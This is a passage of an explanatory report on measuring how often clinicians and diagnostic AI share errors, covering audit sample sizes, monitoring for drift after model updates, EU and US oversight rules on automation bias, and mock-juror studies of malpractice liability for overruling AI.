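An AI that fails the test may still be helpful. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician. Their example has 140 disagreements. If the second clinician settled 90% of them correctly, 14 errors would remain, plus the 15 shared ones, for a total of 29, compared with 95 for the first clinician alone. If the errors were unrelated, the total would be about 23, so the overlap reduces the number of errors prevented from about 72 to 66. Disputed cases may be harder than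 average, but even a second clinician who was right on only half of them would bring the total down to 85.

A hospital could instead estimate total errors under its planned workflow, with and without the AI, and set a limit on shared errors per 1,000 cases. The ratio would still be useful as a warning against trusting agreement too much.

### How many cases an audit needs

Shared errors are rare, so a small audit can't measure them precisely. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the shared-error rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. The whole interval is above the limit of 0.855% (1.2 times 0.7125%), so the model fails. If the interval had included the limit, the audit would have been too small to show whether the model passed, and the hospital would have had to add cases or restrict the model's use.

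With 1,000 cases and these error rates, the rule works out as follows:

| Shared errors | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Pass |
| 3 to 14 | Undecided |
| 15 or more | Fail |

A pair with unrelated errors would share about seven errors, so it would nearly always be undecided. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a pair would pass only 3% of the time. A pair that truly shared errors on 1.5% of cases would clearly fail only about half the time.

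Even with 20,000 cases, a pair with unrelated errors would pass only 60% of the time. It would share about 143 errors on average, and it could pass with at most 145. Raising its chance of passing to 90% would take roughly 40,000 cases. At ten minutes per case, clinicians would need more than 3,300 hours to answer 20,000 cases unaided, and establishing the correct diagnoses would take additional time.

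Much of this burden comes from the limit of 1.2, which leaves so little room above chance. With a limit of 2, a pair with unrelated errors would pass about 43% of audits of 1,000 cases and 97% of audits of 3,000. However, the hospital would then tolerate a true rate of up to 14 shared errors per 1,000 cases instead of eight or nine.

Hospitals could also combine their data, with twenty sites each contributing 1,000 cases. They would have to use the same version of the model, give it the same kind of information and score answers in the same way. Even then, merging the tables can create overlap that exists at none of the sites. Suppose a clinician and an AI are each wrong on 5% of cases at one hospital and 20% at another, with unrelated errors at both. With 1,000 cases from each hospital, the pair shares about 42 errors. In the merged table, each is wrong on 12.5% of cases, so we would expect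 only about 31 shared errors if their errors were unrelated. The ratio of actual to expected shared errors is 1.36, and the pair appears to fail.

To avoid this, analysts can calculate the expected number separately for each hospital and add up the results. But the total describes only the average hospital. Amoei and colleagues treat complementarity as a local property that depends on the task, the mix of cases, the model version and the workflow, so one site could have a serious problem that the total doesn't show. Analysts could still use a small local audit to look for signs that a hospital differs greatly from the others.

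### Cases that could cause serious harm

Missing a heart attack is far worse than mistaking one minor infection for another, so Amoei and colleagues want a separate, tighter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm. If such cases make up 1% of the total, an audit of 1,000 cases will include about ten. Finding no shared errors in those ten is weak reassurance, because the 95% confidence interval for the shared error rate still extends to 28%. To bring the upper end below 1%, a hospital would need about 380 serious cases with no shared errors, which means auditing about 38,000 cases.

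Collecting serious cases deliberately would be quicker, for example by selecting past patients whose later tests confirmed a heart attack or sepsis. Like the study of women with cancer in the second breast, such a sample can reveal shared misses but not shared false alarms. It also has to stay separate from the general audit, because including it would distort the overall error rates.

All these calculations assume that the hospital knows the correct diagnosis. As in the expert panel example, a panel that relies on the same record can miss most of the shared errors, and a larger audit would not reveal them.

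### Monitoring after launch

An audit describes one version of a model, and clinicians who may never have worked with it. Both can change. Amoei and colleagues use the term "complementarity drift" for a model's becoming a worse partner over time, which can happen even while it becomes more accurate. Suppose an update to the model in their example has this effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
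| AI's accuracy | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| Errors only the AI makes | 60 | 35 |
| Clinician's errors that the AI gets right | 80 | 70 |
| Shared errors | 15 | 25 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the new version as more accurate, but it may be worse for patients, depending on the workflow. If a second clinician settles 90% of disagreements correctly, total errors rise from 29 to about 36, because the first clinician and the AI now agree on more wrong diagnoses.

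To notice such a change, the hospital has to keep checking samples of its cases against the correct diagnoses and filling in the table. Even then, a rise from 15 shared errors in one set of 1,000 patients to 25 in another could easily be random variation (p = 0.11). Running both versions on the original audit cases gives a much more precise comparison. The hospital already has the clinicians' answers and the correct diagnoses for those cases, so only the AI has to diagnose them again. However, the stored cases will become less representative over time, and they can't show how clinicians respond to the new version.

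Updates may arrive often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers agree a plan for future changes, then make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Under the proposed audit, any material change of version would still require a new local check, which Amoei and colleagues concede will be hardest where suppliers update frequently.

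For this reason, they want hospitals to secure certain rights before buying, including the right to see evidence about how the model fails, to access its logs, and to run it in "silent mode", in which it processes real cases without showing anyone its answers. Named people should have the power to pause the system.

They also recommend that reviewers concentrate on suspicious cases instead of checking a fixed share of all cases. Triggers for review would include fabricated content, unsupported citations, answers that change between runs, and patients with rare, atypical or urgent conditions. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it can't measure how common shared errors are, because the chosen cases are harder than average. It could also miss an error in an ordinary-looking case where the clinician and the AI confidently agree. A hospital therefore also needs a random sample drawn from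 all cases, including those with no disagreement or warning sign.

### Finding out what clinicians would have said

Once clinicians see the AI's answers, their final diagnoses no longer show which errors they would have made alone. If they agree with the AI more often over time, that could mean that the AI has improved, that they have learned from it, or that they have stopped checking its answers. AHRQ describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to reviewer of the AI's output, and shares the concern that clinicians may become less skilled at diagnosing without AI.

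Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record a diagnosis in every case before seeing the AI's. If the software requires this, the hospital continuously collects unaided diagnoses. It can then measure how often clinicians abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI suggestion, and how often they reject a correct suggestion.

These first answers may not stay comparable with those from the original audit. A clinician who knows that the AI is about to respond might put less effort into the first answer. More first answers would then be wrong, and the system would look more valuable because the AI would appear to rescue more cases. To test for this, a hospital could occasionally ask for a final diagnosis without saying whether an AI answer will follow.

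Periodic readings without the AI matter most where it works alongside the clinician from the start, as with software that marks suspicious tissue during a procedure. The hospital could switch off the display for a random sample of cases while the AI continues to record its findings. For a scan or a written case, the hospital could show the clinician those findings after they have answered, so that the patient still benefits. In a live procedure such as a colonoscopy, showing them afterward may be too late, so the hospital has to weigh the benefit of measuring skill against the risk of a missed growth.

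### The EU's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply a high-risk AI system in a form that lets its human overseers "remain aware" of this tendency, understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system.

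These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, and those for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* confirms that medical devices fall under the 2028 date, a year after the original one.

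Clinicians can know about a bias and still be swayed by it. In the planted-error trial in Pakistan, even physicians trained to evaluate AI critically scored much lower when given wrong advice.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act places the awareness duty on the provider, although the hospital controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload, training and the working environment. The European Commission's *Article 26* does require hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this should include making those people aware of automation bias, but Article 26 doesn't say so. They also fear that providers will try to meet their own duty by just adding a notice, though they argue that the Act's demand for effective oversight calls for measures that reduce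 the bias.

Enforcement would be difficult because one wrong decision rarely proves automation bias. The person might have made the same mistake alone, and often nobody knows what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might look at the instructions people received or at time stamps that suggest they hardly checked. The records from a paired-error audit would be much better evidence, because they would contain the unaided answers, the AI's answers, the final decisions and the correct diagnoses for many cases.

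The Act does not require such records. *Article 72*, its rule on monitoring after sale, requires providers to collect data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. A provider could comply by tracking the AI's accuracy without learning which of its errors clinicians share.

### American and international guidance

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so an AI that reads mammograms remains a device. A language model that works from written notes might be exempt if it meets the other conditions. One condition, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation,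 so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the revision removed automation bias and time pressure from the test of whether software merely supports a clinician's decision. However, the National Law Review reports that the FDA now considers time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

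That condition assumes that clinicians who can check the reasoning will notice when it is wrong, but the evidence for this is poor. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment became less accurate when a wrong answer came with an explanation. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the fabrications in medical information written by GPT-4o and did no better when the stakes were higher. The study used simulated cases, and experienced doctors might detect more.

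Ashoo, a physician, also explains why checking is laborious. A reader has to confirm that each cited source exists, that the AI interpreted it correctly, and that the conclusion follows from all the sources together and fits the patient. The recommendation can be wrong even if every citation is accurate. A doctor who does all three steps does much of the work that the AI was supposed to save.

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI systems that count as devices, from development through use. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, reports that the 67-page draft covers the user interface, risks and data management. Amoei and colleagues still cited it as a draft in October 2026.

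Amoei and colleagues also examined the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which can process images as well as text. The guidance and the FDA draft both call for monitoring throughout a system's life. But they write that neither explains how a hospital can measure the overlap between clinicians' and AI errors before adopting a system, or how to use that measurement in deciding whether to adopt it. They know of no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires this either.

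The European and American rules therefore give a human the chance to correct the AI but don't require evidence that this person catches its errors. Regulators could require that evidence without making every hospital audit 20,000 cases. They could ask suppliers to release their systems' answers for each case, so that hospitals could compare them with their own clinicians' answers and combine the results.

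### Malpractice and the cost of overruling AI

A clinician who is allowed to overrule an AI may still have good reason to fear doing so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November on experiments with mock jurors. In the main experiment, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing something on a scan, and each decided whether the radiologist was liable.

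In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in the brain. The figures below combine Bettelheim's account with Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

| What participants were told | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI found the bleeding | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but was much more likely to lose the case if the AI had been right. An error shared with the AI was therefore safer for the radiologist than an error made alone, although shared errors are more dangerous for patients.

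The experiment gives radiologists a reason to follow an AI's warnings in particular. They may lose in court if they wrongly dismiss one, but are less likely to be sued over a follow-up scan that finds nothing. Bernstein worries that this will encourage defensive medicine, with more unnecessary tests and anxious patients. Fear of a lawsuit could also do some good. It might have led the arbitrators in the London screening study to recall more of the women whose cancers the AI had flagged, though also more of those with false alarms.

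Learning about the AI's mistakes made participants more lenient toward radiologists. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once participants learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Bettelheim reports that disclosing error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

The order of work also matters. In a second experiment by the same group, 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of bleeding. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it. This gives hospitals a legal as well as a medical reason to have radiologists record an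 answer before seeing the AI's. However, the second radiologist also read the scan twice, so participants may have been responding to the extra effort rather than the independent first reading. The experiment also didn't test how they would judge a radiologist who abandoned a correct first answer because of the AI.

Similar attitudes appear in decisions about treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose and whose patient was then harmed. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. The table shows participants'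 ratings of how reasonable the decision was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who judged | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted unusual dose | Rejected unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All four groups thought worse of a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, choosing the standard one instead did not clearly improve their opinion of the doctor. The German physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts whom they appoint. The pressure on doctors to agree with the AI may therefore not be limited to jury systems. However, these physicians came from university hospitals and might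 judge differently from experienced court experts.

Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 to 0.7 points between the two experiments. The samples and exclusion rules differed, so attitudes may not have changed, but the drop is a reason not to treat the size of the penalty as fixed.

None of these experiments involved a real trial. Participants read short summaries and did not hear opposing experts or discuss the case with other jurors. Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents in radiology, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The experiments also only cover cases where a patient has already been harmed. A doctor who overrules the AI only when it is wrong will harm fewer patients, so fewer will have a reason to sue, and this could outweigh a harsher judgement in the remaining cases.

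Doctors may still act on the fear. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too serious. If they agree with AI more often as a result, a hospital's measurement from before launch will underestimate the errors that doctors and AI share.

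Professional policy leaves the responsibility with the doctor. Ashoo quotes the Federation of State Medical Boards, which said in 2024 that the physician "should be held accountable for any harms that occur" from using AI. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Depending on the wording, such a shield could make the imbalance worse by protecting doctors who followed bad AI advice but not those who overruled good advice. Agreeing with the AI would then be legally safer still. The association also wants companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data, which would give courts the kind of error rates that made mock jurors more lenient.
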